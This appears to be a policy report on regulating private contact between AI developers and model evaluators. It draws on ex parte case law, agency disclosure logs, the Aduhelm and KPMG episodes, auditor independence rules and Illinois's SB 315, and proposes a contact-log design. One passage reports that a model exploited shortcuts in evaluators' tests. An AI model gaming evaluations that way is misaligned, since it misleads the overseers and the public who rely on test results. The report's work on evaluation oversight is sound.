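The Supreme Court then made a general ban harder to defend when it told lower courts, in *Vermont Yankee* (1978), to stop imposing procedures on agencies beyond those in the APA. By 1981, when it decided *Sierra Club v. Costle*, the D.C. Circuit had little interest in extending the ban. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had set limits on sulfur dioxide from new coal-fired power plants, and an environmental group objected to nine meetings held after the comment period closed, including one with President Carter. The group also complained of pressure from Senator Robert Byrd, who was worried about the effect on coal.

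The court upheld the limits and gave several reasons for allowing such contact. Congress had declined to extend the 1976 ban to informal rulemaking, though some people had urged it to. Officials who make general policy are unelected, so part of their legitimacy comes from being open to the people their rules affect. Talking to an industry can also give the agency information it needs and help companies prepare to comply.

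The judges kept some protections. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA could not base a rule on information missing from its public file, so it might have to summarize an important conversation there even though the statute mentioned only documents. The EPA did not have to summarize the meeting with the President because it relied on no information from it. The court admitted that presidential pressure could change a rule in ways no judge would detect, and accepted that risk. It was less tolerant of pressure unrelated to the merits. In an earlier case, a congressman had threatened to withhold money for Washington's subway unless the transportation secretary approved a bridge, and the court had held that a decision based on such a threat would be invalid. By that standard, an agency could not raise a safety score in response to a developer's threat to withhold its next model.

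One of the other EPA meetings shows a practical alternative to secrecy. On April 5, 1979, the coal industry presented new data to the agency. The environmental group knew the time and agenda in advance, attended, questioned the industry's assumptions and sent a written rebuttal two weeks later. The court saw no unfairness in the meeting, even though the comment period had ended.

These four cases concerned informal rulemaking, but the D.C. Circuit's *Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization v. Federal Labor Relations Authority* (1982) involved a formal adjudication, so section 557(d) applied in full. Air traffic controllers had gone on an illegal strike, and a three-member labor board had to decide whether to strip their union of its right to represent them. While the case was pending, the transportation secretary phoned two of the members and asked for a quick decision. One of them,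 Leon Applewhaite, told him to file a written motion, and the aviation agency did so that afternoon.

Applewhaite later had dinner with Albert Shanker, a friend who led a teachers' union. Near the end of the meal, Shanker argued that taking away the status of the controllers' union would amount to "killing a union". Applewhaite had favored that penalty earlier the same day. He spent more than two weeks exploring milder penalties, then voted for the original one.

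Shanker was an interested person even though he was not a party, and the court called his approach unacceptable. Applewhaite should have ended the conversation. The judges were less sure about the phone calls, since the secretary had avoided the merits, but they thought the members should have put the calls on the record because the question was close. In a formal proceeding about a model, the same doubt would arise if a developer asked when the agency would finish and mentioned the model's launch date.

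Still, the court let the decision stand. An improper contact does not automatically cancel a decision. Judges ask whether it "irrevocably tainted" the process, considering how serious it was, whether it may have affected the result, who benefited, whether opponents could reply and whether a new proceeding would achieve anything. Shanker had made no threats or promises, his side lost, and the board had already heard his arguments from others. The court had to order a special hearing, which ran for about two weeks, to establish these facts. Much of that hearing might have been unnecessary if Applewhaite had written a memo the next morning.

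### The Administrative Conference's position

The dispute over *Home Box Office* also led ACUS to issue *Ex parte Communications in Informal Rulemaking Proceedings* (Recommendation 77-3, 1977). It opposed a general ban on private contact because a ban would make rulemaking slower and more formal, and might keep useful information from agencies. But it identified three problems with such contact: officials may be influenced in secret, courts may lack important information, and other people may be unable to reply.

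The first two problems are fairly easy to remedy. ACUS wanted agencies to put written comments on the merits in a public file once they had proposed a rule, and to experiment with summaries of significant conversations. Agencies could withhold information protected by freedom-of-information law. The third problem is harder because, to guarantee everyone a chance to reply, an agency would have to identify all the interested people and treat them as parties, which would turn rulemaking into a trial with perhaps thousands of participants.

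By 2014, ACUS no longer treated these summaries as an experiment. Under Recommendation 2014-4, an agency may ask its visitors to write them, though the agency remains responsible for adequate disclosure. If an agency relies on significant new information that arrives after the comment period, it should publish the information and consider reopening the comment period. It should offer meetings without regard to viewpoint, and consider a public meeting if it cannot meet with everyone who asks. ACUS accepts that agencies may need stricter limits for rules that settle competing claims to a valuable privilege.

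The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) advises against any limits on private contact before an agency issues a proposal. Conversations at that stage help the agency gather facts, write a better proposal and find common ground, and they are less likely to do harm. Outsiders can still comment on whatever the agency proposes. When an evaluator and a developer discuss a draft report, however, nobody else normally gets to comment before the evaluator publishes it, so ACUS's argument for unrestricted early contact is weaker for model testing.

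ACUS's recommendations are not binding. But an agency that adopts them as its own rules can be held to them, just as the FCC was held to the deadline it ignored in the St. Louis case.

### Four ways the government might use a test

| Government action | Is private contact forbidden? | Must the agency disclose it? | How sure is the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pre-release test | No, the APA is silent | No | Very sure |
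| General rule setting test thresholds | Usually not | Information the agency relies on, but not every contact | Fairly sure |
| Order suspending one named model | Yes, if a statute requires a formal hearing | Yes, on the same condition | Sure with a formal hearing, unsure without one |
| License to release a model | Yes, if a statute requires a formal hearing | Yes, on the same condition | Sure with a formal hearing, unsure without one |

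When CAISI tests a model by agreement, section 557(d) does not apply, because CAISI is not making a rule or issuing an order or license. The developer may privately dispute any result. Those exchanges could still become public if the Commerce Department later used the findings to justify a rule. The department would probably have to disclose the information it relied on, because *Home Box Office* required this even for information received before the agency proposed a rule.

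Suppose an agency required extra safeguards for any model that scored above a certain level on a hacking test. Unless Congress required a formal hearing, the agency would make this rule through informal rulemaking, and developers could phone officials to argue for a higher threshold even after the agency had proposed the rule. The public would see the data behind the rule but might not learn who had called. Congress could change this by requiring a fuller public file, as it did for the EPA.

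A threshold could also raise the problem in the St. Louis case. If an agency set it just above one company's model and just below a rival's, the rival could argue that the agency had really decided a contest between two businesses. The argument is untested, and it is clearly weaker here because only one station could have the television channel, while the government can allow any number of models onto the market.

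An order suspending one model would be an adjudication, but not necessarily a formal one. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could use two of its models, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. The department acted under export control law, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most such decisions from section 557.

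The constitutional guarantee of due process would still apply to an informal suspension. In the EPA case, the D.C. Circuit accepted that when agency decision-makers act like judges, fairness can require shielding them from private contact, and even a conversation with the White House may need to go on the record. But the court gave no clear test for which contacts would make an informal order unlawful. The developer's complaint would be strongest if a rival or an evaluator had privately urged the suspension and the developer had no chance to answer.

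Licensing is also a form of adjudication. Section 557 relaxes some procedures for initial licenses, such as by letting an agency skip the usual recommended decision when it urgently needs to act, but it does not relax the ban on private contact. If Congress created a license to release AI models and required a formal hearing, the ban would clearly apply. It would probably start before the hearing was announced, because a developer whose application automatically led to a hearing would know that the announcement was coming.

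Ex parte rules could damage the tests. If the people who test the model also help decide on the license, the developer could not privately tell them that the testing software was rejecting correct answers. Congress or the agency could avoid this by having the tests finished before the developer applies, or by letting developers give technical help through a channel that every party can see.

A statute that only mentioned a "hearing" would leave more doubt. In *City of West Chicago v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1983), another federal appeals court allowed the nuclear regulator to amend a license without a formal hearing, although the law gave interested people a right to a hearing. If Congress wanted to restrict private contact over AI licenses, it would do better to write the restriction into the law than to rely on the word "hearing".

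### Whether a test has an opposing party

A reasonable objection to all of these comparisons is that an evaluator measures something, whereas a judge or a licensing board chooses between claims. For example, nobody expects a lab technician who calls a company about a contaminated sample to invite the company's competitors to listen in.

The statute gives this objection some support. A private communication is ex parte only if some party had no notice of it. If the developer is the only party to a license application, its conversations with the agency arguably leave no party out. The energy regulator's rule, which it tried to relax for market monitors, applied only to contested proceedings.

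But people often need to contest facts more than opinions. Tenenbaum's letter gave a figure for the number of households, and the market monitors were supposed to report objective information. In *Home Box Office*, the D.C. Circuit said that factual claims and expert opinions can both be biased, inaccurate or incomplete, and that opponents may expose the fault. Outsiders could do the same for a model test. A rival developer may know that a supposed software error is really a weakness in the model, and it has a commercial reason to speak up if a competitor gets an easier test. Users and the public bear the risk if a developer talks an evaluator out of a correct finding.

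The broad definition of "interested person" recognizes such interests, but it only determines who may not approach officials in private. It does not make a rival or a user a party with a right to notice, and no agency could identify everyone whom a widely used model might affect. Outsiders would depend on the public file, and the agency may have good reason to withhold details from a file on a dangerous ability.

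The objection is right about voluntary tests under current law, but it weakens as more depends on the result. When METR lowered its estimate for GPT-5.4 because the model had exploited shortcuts in the tests, no license was at stake. If an agency were deciding in a formal hearing whether to license the same model, the developer could not legally call the agency in private to ask for that correction, even if the developer was right.

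## Logging contact and deciding who may read the log

A log allows a developer to call an evaluator privately while leaving a record that someone else can check. US regulators have kept such records for decades, though they disagree about who should write them and who should read them. Four of their systems cover most of the choices that an AI contact log would involve, and three of them offer some evidence of what goes wrong, although none was designed for AI tests.

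### Telecommunications: the visitor writes the notice

After losing the *Home Box Office* case in 1977, the FCC wrote rules for what it now calls "permit-but-disclose" proceedings, which include most of its rulemaking. Anyone may argue a case to its decision-makers in private, but must then report the conversation. The current version of eCFR's *Permit-but-disclose proceedings* gives that person two business days to file a memo that names everyone who took part and summarizes the data and arguments. A list of topics is not enough, and one or two sentences usually aren't either. Someone who only repeated material from an earlier filing can cite the page or paragraph instead of summarizing it. Any document shown to FCC staff also goes into the file.

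The visitor also sends the memo to the officials who were there, and they can ask for corrections. The FCC lists new memos publicly, generally at least twice a week, and anyone can read them. If a memo contains confidential information, the visitor files a redacted copy online and the full version on paper. Deadlines are tighter in the week before the commissioners meet, when the FCC forbids most contact. A visitor who talks to officials under an exception that week must report it the same day, and opponents have until the end of the next business day to reply.

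FCC staff can report suspected violations to the agency's General Counsel, who can refer them to the Enforcement Bureau for a fine, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Implements Revisions to Ex Parte Lobbying Rule* (2011) explains. The FCC may not have used this power much. In Marcus Spectrum Solutions' *Maybe This ex parte Kerfuffle Will Lead to Real Reform*, a longtime critic of the agency counted 14 entries on its enforcement page in 2011 and only two in each of the next two years. Better compliance could explain the drop just as well as a loss of interest in enforcement.

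Before 2011, visitors to the FCC had to file a notice only if they had presented something new, and they judged for themselves what was new. The FCC's *Amendment of the Commission’s Ex Parte Rules and Other Procedural Rules* (2011) ended that rule. It cites a 2007 review by Congress's audit office of hundreds of notices from four rulemakings. Most seemed to comply, but one left out whom the visitor represented and what they had discussed, and another described new research without attaching it. Some companies argued that the small number of known violations proved the old rule worked. The FCC answered that it could hardly detect violations when nobody had to report an ordinary meeting. An AI log would have the same weakness if it covered only the contacts that a developer considered important.

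The FCC's rule also has an exception for proceedings with only one party, which may talk freely with the FCC and file nothing. Most AI tests would fall under this exception, so the case for an AI log has to rest on the interests of the people who will rely on the result, not on fairness to an opponent.

### Railroads: disclosure replaces a ban

In 2018, the Surface Transportation Board, which regulates freight railroads, replaced its predecessor's 1977 ban on private contact during rulemaking with a disclosure requirement. Once the Board has proposed a regulation, a company can meet a Board member until 20 days before the deadline for reply comments, which leaves other parties time to respond to what the company said. Within two business days of the meeting, the company must submit a memo that gives the date, the place, the names and job titles of those present, and the data and arguments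 discussed. It must also attach anything it showed at the meeting. Officials can send back a vague memo, and the Board posts an acceptable one online within five days. If part of the memo is confidential, the company submits a full version and a redacted one, and outsiders can read the full version only under an order that binds them to secrecy.

Under *49 C.F.R. Part 1102*, the Board can punish a deliberate violation by suspending a person's right to practice before it, denying a party the benefit it was seeking, or dismissing an employee who took part.

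In April 2026 the Board wrote that these procedures had "worked well" (Surface Transportation Board's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2026)). An agency's praise for its own rule is weak evidence, but the same document gives better evidence by reporting that so many companies asked for meetings in the short time between the first round of comments and the cutoff that they strained the Board's resources. Public memos clearly did not stop companies from wanting to talk, but we don't know whether the companies spoke as frankly as they would have off the record.

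The Board is now considering whether to allow short "technical and clarifying" conversations, similar to a developer's technical call, between parties and the employees working on a case. At present, a party with a narrow question about evidence often has to file a motion because it cannot ask those employees. The conversations would be logged in the same way, though the Board accepts that the answer to a strictly technical question could affect the outcome. Small railroads support the idea. Their trade association, ASLRRA, argued in its *Petition for Rulemaking* (2026) that unclear rules cost small companies disproportionately and that brief logged conversations would be cheaper than motions. It wanted a narrow definition so that nobody could use them for advocacy. A group of rail customers opposed both wider access to staff and later meetings, because companies with more resources might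 save their best arguments for private conversations.

### Drugs: the agency writes the minutes

Drug companies meet the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) throughout development, for example to agree on the design of a clinical trial. Each meeting usually involves only one company, as an AI test does, but the agency still keeps a record because both sides need to know later what they agreed.

Under guidance that the FDA (2026) finalized in August, the agency writes the official minutes and sends them to the company within 30 days. The minutes list agreements, disagreements, open issues and next steps in bullet points. They are not a transcript, and FDA policy prohibits recording. The company usually sums up the discussion aloud before the meeting ends so that both sides can catch misunderstandings. It can later dispute the minutes in writing. The FDA may leave them unchanged or correct them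 in an addendum that also notes any remaining objections from the company. The guidance is nonbinding, and its section on minutes sets no penalty for leaving a conversation out.

Much of the contact between the FDA and Biogen over Aduhelm, the company's Alzheimer's drug, went unrecorded. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two trials of the drug after an independent analysis found that they would probably fail. Two months later its head of research discussed the data with a senior FDA official at a conference, and the official suggested a formal meeting. *The High Price of Aduhelm’s Approval* (2022), a staff report from the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, found that the FDA and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in the year from July 2019. The FDA had some record of more than 40 meetings of a joint working group, though it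 had not documented all of them properly. Nobody had recorded another 66 calls and substantive email exchanges among subgroups of the working group. The FDA could not tell the investigators how many meetings there had been.

The FDA approved the drug in June 2021, although no member of its outside advisory committee had voted to recommend traditional approval. This does not prove that an unrecorded call changed the decision, and the FDA's internal review found that its dealings with Biogen before the committee met were appropriate, if unusually extensive. But the case is the best evidence in these systems for a common objection to logs, that conversations will move to unlogged channels. The move need not have been deliberate, since a working group split into subgroups that used phone and email. A log limited to scheduled meetings would likewise have missed METR's Slack discussions with Anthropic.

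### Credit ratings: competing agencies get the evidence

When a bank turns a pool of loans into bonds, it pays a credit-rating agency to judge how risky the bonds are. The agency may be lenient because it hopes to be hired again, much as an evaluator may want to be invited back. The Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) Rule 17g-5 is meant to limit this by giving competing agencies the same evidence.

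Before issuing a rating, the hired agency must get the bank's written promise to post all the material it provides for the rating on a password-protected website when it gives that material to the agency. The public has no access to the site. The hired agency keeps a list of the bonds it is currently rating, with the address of each site. A competing agency gets access by certifying each year that it will use the material only for ratings and keep it confidential. If it looks at ten or more bonds in a year, it must rate at least 10% of them, which discourages browsing.

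The rule makes no exception for phone calls, so a bank must also post what it tells the agency by phone. The agency may not issue the rating without the bank's promise to post. It must also have good reason to rely on that promise, which is harder to show if the bank has broken such promises before. The rule covers only what the bank tells the agency, so competitors do not learn what the agency said in reply.

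The rule suggests a use for logs not found in the other systems. A second evaluator, the equivalent of a competing rating agency, could read the same private evidence and reach its own conclusion about a developer's safety case. This would be harder to arrange in AI testing than in credit rating, because AI testing has few qualified evaluators and no regulator that licenses them.

### What an AI contact log should contain

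The first decision is which contacts to log. A rule based on subject matter is safer than one based on the type of meeting, given what happened with Aduhelm. The log could cover any message or conversation about the test setup, results, conclusions, publication, payment or future access, wherever it takes place. It could exclude contact that is only about scheduling. Regulators commonly make a similar distinction. For instance, the Postal Regulatory Commission's *Ex Parte Communications* (2016) proposed to exempt questions about procedure and the status of a case, as long as those issues were not in dispute.

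Scheduling questions can still put pressure on evaluators, and the FCC has a useful rule for deciding which ones to disclose. A question about timing needs no notice unless the caller says why the timing matters or when they would like a decision. Under that rule, an AI log would leave out a developer's question about when a test will finish, unless the developer also mentioned a launch date.

An entry should also describe the substance of the contact. The Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2100.2* (1970) required reports to summarize the discussion and specify any commitment that officials had made, not just give the date, the names and a general subject. An AI log should have a separate field for commitments, because an evaluator who agrees on the phone to delay a report has made a concession even if no score changes. Another field should record what changed as a result of the contact,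 which would have helped to explain why METR's list of issues with Anthropic's report shrank.

The developer and the evaluator should each write part of the entry, because the developer knows best what it was arguing and only the evaluator knows why it changed the test. The developer could draft the account of its argument, and the evaluator could check it and add the result. If they disagree about what somebody said, the log should keep both versions, as the FDA does with a company's remaining objections. Later corrections should have their own date and leave the original text visible.

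Two business days is a reasonable deadline for the first draft of a conversation's record. The FDA's 30-day deadline would be too slow, because the record of a conversation during a month-long test could arrive after the test ended. Both sides should keep the log for at least as long as the developer offers the model, and preferably for some years after, since disputes tend to start late. Financial auditors keep their working papers for the same reason.

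Logging contact takes time, and small evaluators have little to spare. The FCC's *Information Collection Being Reviewed by the Federal Communications Commission* (2020) gives the best available figure. It estimated 45 minutes per notice and 34,500 notices a year from 11,500 filers, or three notices and a little over two hours per filer. In two of the railroad regulator's proceedings, memos ran from one to six pages. At the FCC's rate, an evaluator and a developer would spend about 15 hours logging 20 conversations during a test, and the developer could do most of the drafting. Slack channels and email threads take less time to log, because the evaluator and developer can archive them automatically and write entries only for exchanges that changed something or included a commitment.

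### A phone call on day 12

Suppose an evaluator has 30 days to test whether a new model's safeguards block requests for help with cyberattacks. By day 11 they have blocked 62 out of 100 requests, and the evaluator shares this result with the developer. On day 12 the developer phones to say that the score is low because of a faulty setup. The log entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
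| Time and channel | Day 12, 3:10–3:35 p.m., phone |
| People | The developer's safeguards engineer and the evaluator's test lead, both by name |
| Who started it | The developer, after seeing the interim result on day 11 |
| Developer's claim | The test account skipped the second of two filters that customers will have |
| Evidence | Account settings, emailed at 4:02 p.m. and attached |
| Evaluator's reply | It would check the settings and rerun the test, and did not say which score it would publish |
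| Commitments | The developer will not change either filter until the rerun is finished |
| What changed | Days 13–14: with both filters on, the safeguards blocked 81 of the same 100 requests and 39 of 50 new ones. The report will give all three results |
| Drafting | Developer drafted on day 13, evaluator added the result on day 14, developer accepted on day 15 |

The call served the developer's interests, since a low score here means weak safeguards. The developer may still have been right, and the log entry lets someone else check. The rerun included 50 new requests because the developer may have seen the first 100 in its own usage records and could have adjusted a filter to block them. The safeguards blocked 78% of the new requests and 81% of the old ones, which shows no sign of such an adjustment. But with only 50 new requests, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so the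 comparison would detect only a large adjustment. The rerun also doesn't show whether customers will get both filters. An overseer could check this by comparing the attached settings with those of the released product.

The public, an oversight body and a rival developer need different amounts of this:

| | Public | Oversight body | Rival developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | With the evaluator's report | As soon as there is a draft entry | With the evaluator's report |
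| The call | The developer disputed the setup on day 12 | The full entry, with names | Same as the public |
| The reason | The test account lacked a protection that customers will have | Which filter, and the account settings | Same as the public, plus the evaluator's conditions for granting a rerun |
| The result | 62%, then 81%, and 78% on new requests | The scores, all the requests and the model's responses | Same as the public |

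The rival needs to know the conditions for a rerun so that it can ask for the same treatment when the evaluator tests the rival's model. It does not need to know how the filters work, which the developer would want to keep secret.

Developers will worry that a log could leak trade secrets like these. The FCC and the railroad regulator protect secrets by having companies file redacted versions, and the SEC's rule relies on a promise of confidentiality. I found no count of leaks under any of these systems, so their long use is only weak evidence that they prevent leaks. Redaction also lets a company hide merely embarrassing information, which is a reason to let an overseer compare the redacted and full versions.

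Dangerous details are harder to handle, and these systems offer little guidance because they deal with material such as memos about railroad rates, which would not help anyone attack a computer. Even the public version of the day-12 entry reveals that a missing protection made a large difference, which might lead an attacker to look for a way around it. If the weakness is serious, the evaluator should publish only that it reran the test after correcting a fault, then publish the rest once the developer has fixed the weakness.

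### Immediate, delayed or restricted disclosure

Immediate publication lets outsiders object before anyone acts on the result. In the example, a security researcher who knew that one of the filters was easy to evade could tell the evaluator on day 16. The FCC and the railroad regulator publish quickly for this reason. But pre-release tests often concern models that the public does not know exist, so an evaluator could hardly publish the names of the people on a call.

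Immediate publication is also the biggest threat to candor. An engineer who would privately admit that a safeguard is weak, which the evaluator badly needs to know, might keep quiet if the admission would be online within a week. When the FCC considered recording every meeting, broadcasters objected that this would inhibit the free flow of information. The FCC decided that recordings were impractical compared with written summaries. The railroad regulator also declined to require video, and the FDA does not allow recordings at all. All three agencies preferred summaries to recordings, but none measured what people stopped saying.

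Delayed disclosure protects more of these conversations. Under the Department of Transportation's *Guidance on Ex Parte Communications*, if someone contacts the department before it proposes a rule, the department first puts the date and participants in the public file, then summarizes the substance when it publishes the proposal. An evaluator could similarly publish a summary of the log with its report. Outsiders would still have some time to object if the report came out before the developer released the model, but after the release they could only help correct the record.

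A log that only an overseer can read protects secrets best, but voluntary testing in the US and Britain has no body assigned to read it. Congressional staff needed 18 months and more than 500,000 pages of documents to piece together the Aduhelm contacts, and they started after the FDA had approved the drug. An overseer could avoid some of that work and delay by checking a random sample of entries against emails and phone records during the test, much as the Gujarat trial rechecked pollution readings. These checks would also give both sides a reason to log calls they would rather leave out.

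For most pre-release tests, the best arrangement is probably to keep a full log that an overseer can read from the start, and to publish a summary in the evaluator's report. Until such an overseer exists, a second evaluator bound to secrecy could check the log. The summary should leave out the names of individual engineers, who have the most to lose by being frank. It should include the number of contacts of each type and how many of them changed the test, since those figures reveal very little about the model.

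## Auditor independence rules and the AI audit laws that borrow from them

Financial auditors in the US talk privately with their clients throughout an audit. They ask how the company recorded a sale, dispute the answer and negotiate corrections, and nobody has to publish a list of these conversations. The law instead regulates the relationship, by setting who may hire and pay the auditor, how much pressure managers may apply and what the auditor must write down. Ex parte law mainly restricts the conversations themselves, and can make a single honest phone call about the merits illegal.

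Auditors could not do their job under a ban on ex parte contact, because the client holds the evidence and employs the people who can explain it. But auditors also serve investors, who take no part in these conversations. *Auditing Standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*, the US audit regulator's rulebook, says auditors have a "fundamental obligation to protect investors" that goes beyond their relationship with the company, even though the company pays them.

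AI evaluators are in a similar position to financial auditors, since they depend on the developer for access while the public relies on the result. In 2026 Illinois became the first state to borrow some financial auditing rules for AI audits, but it left out several that deal most directly with private contact.

### Who hires, pays and later employs the auditor

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and took the choice of auditor away from the managers whose accounts the auditor checks. Under eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, a company on a US stock exchange generally needs an audit committee made up of independent directors, who may not take consulting or advisory fees from the company. The committee hires the auditor, oversees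 its work and settles disagreements between the auditor and managers over financial reporting. It also sets the auditor's fee, which the company must pay.

Because the audit committee hires the auditor, a finance chief can argue with the auditor about a number but cannot fire the auditor for refusing to change it. An AI developer could set up a similar committee to hire its evaluators. This would probably help, but the protection would be weaker than in finance. Audit committee members represent shareholders, who lose money when accounts are false. An AI developer's shareholders may gain from an early launch, while people outside the company bear much of the risk.

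The main independence rule is Rule 2-01, part of the SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*. Its general test is whether a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would think the auditor capable of impartial judgment. The rule also lists ties that fail this test. An audit firm, the people working on the audit and their spouses and dependents may not own any shares in the client. The fee may not depend on the finding. The firm may not keep the client's books or design its financial systems, because it would then be auditing its own work. An AI evaluator who helped build a developer's safeguards and then tested them would also be checking their own work.

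Rule 2-01 only partly removes an auditor's hope of being rehired. The partner who leads an audit must step down after five consecutive years and stay off that client's audit for another five, but the firm can keep the client indefinitely. Requiring firms to rotate doesn't guarantee honesty. Gujarat limited its pollution auditors to three years with one plant, and they still filed false readings.

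The rule also restricts job moves between the audit firm and its client. If a member of the audit team takes a senior finance or management post at the client too soon, the audit firm loses its independence and the client needs a new auditor. People call this the one-year cooling-off period, but the wait can last well over a year because the SEC counts the year back from the start of an audit cycle, not from the person's last day on the team. Anyone who worked ten hours or less on the audit is exempt, unless they led it or reviewed its quality. A client's former employee may join the audit firm but may not take part in auditing any period in which they worked for the client.

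A cooling-off period doesn't stop an auditor from discussing a job with the client during the audit, so the SEC expects the largest firms to make staff report such negotiations promptly. The firm must then take the person off the audit at once and review the work they have already done on it. This is one of the few financial audit rules that a conversation alone can trigger, and an evaluator with ten employees could adopt it right away.

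### Threats and misleading information

Rule 13b2-2, which the SEC explains in *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* (2003), lets managers and auditors argue as hard as they like. But directors, officers and people acting under their direction may not coerce, manipulate, mislead or fraudulently influence an auditor if they know, or should know, that success could make the company's accounts materially misleading. The SEC says managers could break the rule by offering the auditor a future job or a consulting contract, supplying a misleading legal analysis, threatening to cancel the audit over an accounting objection, or trying to have an objecting partner removed. A manager can break the rule even if the auditor doesn't give in.

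Some commenters on the draft rule asked the SEC to add undue time pressure and failure to make people available to the auditor. The SEC answered that either could violate the rule in some circumstances. It also read the rule to cover talks about hiring the auditor and the period after an audit when the auditor is deciding whether to withdraw a report.

Other commenters worried that the rule would make people afraid to speak to auditors, since it punishes carelessness as well as deliberate lies. The SEC replied that it had for years brought cases against people who carelessly sent auditors misleading confirmations, and that it did not intend to punish reasonable mistakes or people who "actively debate accounting or auditing issues". The SEC's dividing line is better for AI tests than the one between correcting facts and arguing about conclusions. Under it, a developer could spend a week telling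 an evaluator that a low safeguard score came from a faulty setup, but could not supply settings it knew to be wrong or threaten to take its next model elsewhere unless the score changed.

The rule is weaker against hints because the SEC accepted that a company may have many legitimate reasons to replace an auditor or cancel a contract. An investigator therefore has to connect the cancellation to the dispute.

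### What the auditor must write down and report

Auditors ask managers to put their most important answers in writing. An archived PCAOB standard treats these written representations as an addition to other checks. For example, the auditor first looks for undisclosed dealings with related parties, such as a supplier owned by a director, and then has managers confirm in writing that they know of no others. METR's assurance checklist for Anthropic worked in much the same way. A manager who signs a false representation to a financial auditor may be breaking Rule 13b2-2, but no comparable rule was written for the answers a developer gives an AI evaluator.

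The auditor also has to report to the audit committee on its dealings with managers. The PCAOB's *AS 1301* requires it to disclose any significant disagreement with them, whether or not it was settled, and any significant difficulties, including delays, unreasonable restrictions and too little time. The auditor must pass on the list of errors that managers chose not to correct, along with other important written communications. It must also tell the committee about significant accounting issues it discussed with managers while seeking the job, which makes it harder for a company to shop for a lenient opinion. The auditor must do all of this before issuing its audit report, and must keep a record of what it told the committee, even if it did so orally.

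The standard sensibly exempts disagreements that arose from incomplete facts and ended when the auditor learned more. Under a similar rule, METR would not have had to report a criticism of Anthropic's 2025 risk report that it dropped because it had misunderstood something. It would have had to report a significant criticism that it still believed but had stopped pressing, so an overseer could have spotted that concession without reading every Slack message.

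That depends on the evaluator noticing that it has conceded a point. A tired reviewer may sincerely decide that the point was minor, leaving no disagreement to report. The underlying records would help in such cases.

The PCAOB's *AS 1215* sets the rules for working papers, the records auditors keep of their work. They must be detailed enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to the job to understand what the team did, when, and with what result, and must include any evidence that contradicts the final conclusion. The auditor has 14 days after releasing its report to assemble the final set and must then keep it for seven years. After the 14 days, nobody may delete anything, and anyone who adds something must give their name, the date and the reason. A separate SEC rule requires auditors to keep emails and other communications that contain conclusions, opinions, analyses or financial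 data about the audit, including those that contradict the final conclusion.

Auditors organize working papers by evidence and conclusions, so the papers, unlike a contact log, may omit a call that produced neither. Investors normally do not see working papers, though PCAOB inspectors can read them and a new auditor may review its predecessor's.

The table matches each control to the types of contact that it mainly affects.

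| Control | Contact it reaches | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Audit committee | Money and future work, unresolved arguments | Takes the decision away from managers |
| Rule 2-01 | Money and jobs | Forbids some ties, delays some job moves |
| Rule 13b2-2 | Correction, argument and job offers | Forbids lies, threats and bribes, allows honest debate |
| Written representations | Factual claims | Puts the client's answers on file |
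| AS 1301 | Argument, obstruction, talks about hiring the auditor | Discloses them to the audit committee |
| AS 1215 and the SEC's retention rule | Technical explanation, correction, argument | Keeps a private record |

Financial auditors and their clients mostly don't bargain over publication, because the auditor's report follows a largely standard form and the client has no right to redact it. They argue about the accounts instead. AI evaluators often negotiate over the text of their reports, and the financial rules are little help with that.

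In the imagined phone call on day 12, a developer told an evaluator that its test account had skipped a filter. Financial audit rules would let the developer make that call without telling the public. The evaluator would have to keep the emailed settings and record the rerun and its result, but it would not have to record who phoned whom unless the call itself was part of the evidence.

### How KPMG obtained the inspectors' lists

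PCAOB staff inspect audit firms by choosing a sample of each firm's audits and examining the working papers. They keep their choices secret until they notify the firm, because a firm that knew the selection early could improve only those papers. The financial system allows constant private contact between auditor and client but forbids some contact between the auditor and its inspector.

KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, wanted to improve its poor inspection results and obtained the secret lists of audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. In 2015 it hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential inspection information with him, and it later hired another. A third person, who still worked at the PCAOB and hoped for a job at KPMG, passed on details of planned inspections. KPMG staff then reviewed and revised the working papers for some of the chosen audits after the firm had issued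 its audit reports.

Someone inside KPMG reported the problem in February 2017, and the firm told the regulators. It parted with five partners and one other employee that April. In June 2019, KPMG admitted the facts and agreed to pay $50 million in a settlement with the SEC that also covered cheating by its auditors on internal training exams.

An AI developer that learned a testing institute's questions in advance could prepare its model for them, much as KPMG revised audit papers after learning which audits the PCAOB would inspect. A contact log would be very unlikely to have caught the KPMG leak, because people passing on stolen lists wouldn't record it. Rules on job talks might have helped, because the people who passed on the information had joined KPMG or wanted to. Shorter deadlines for finishing records also help. The PCAOB then gave auditors 45 days after a report to finish assembling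 their papers, and the current limit of 14 days leaves less time to change them unnoticed.

### What Illinois requires of AI auditors

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. It goes further than the laws of California and New York by requiring developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, and applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, earned over $500 million in the previous year.

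The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each of these developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The auditor checks whether the developer has done this and met related duties, such as publishing a report on each new model. The auditor does not judge whether the models are safe, so a developer that faithfully follows a weak framework could pass.

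Two of the independence rules come almost directly from financial auditing. A developer may not hire an auditor if either company has a financial interest in the other, and it may not let the audit's results determine whether or how much it pays. The auditor must also have demonstrated competence, including experience working with people who understand the safety of the most advanced models.

The Illinois Act does not define "financial interest". Shares clearly count, but it is less clear whether a consulting contract or free credit for using the developer's models would. Rule 2-01 would deal with those separately, as services and business relationships. The Act also has no cooling-off period, no limit on how long one auditor may serve and no independent committee to choose the auditor. The developer picks the auditor and can pick a different one the next year, so it can reward or punish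 an auditor even if every payment is fixed in advance.

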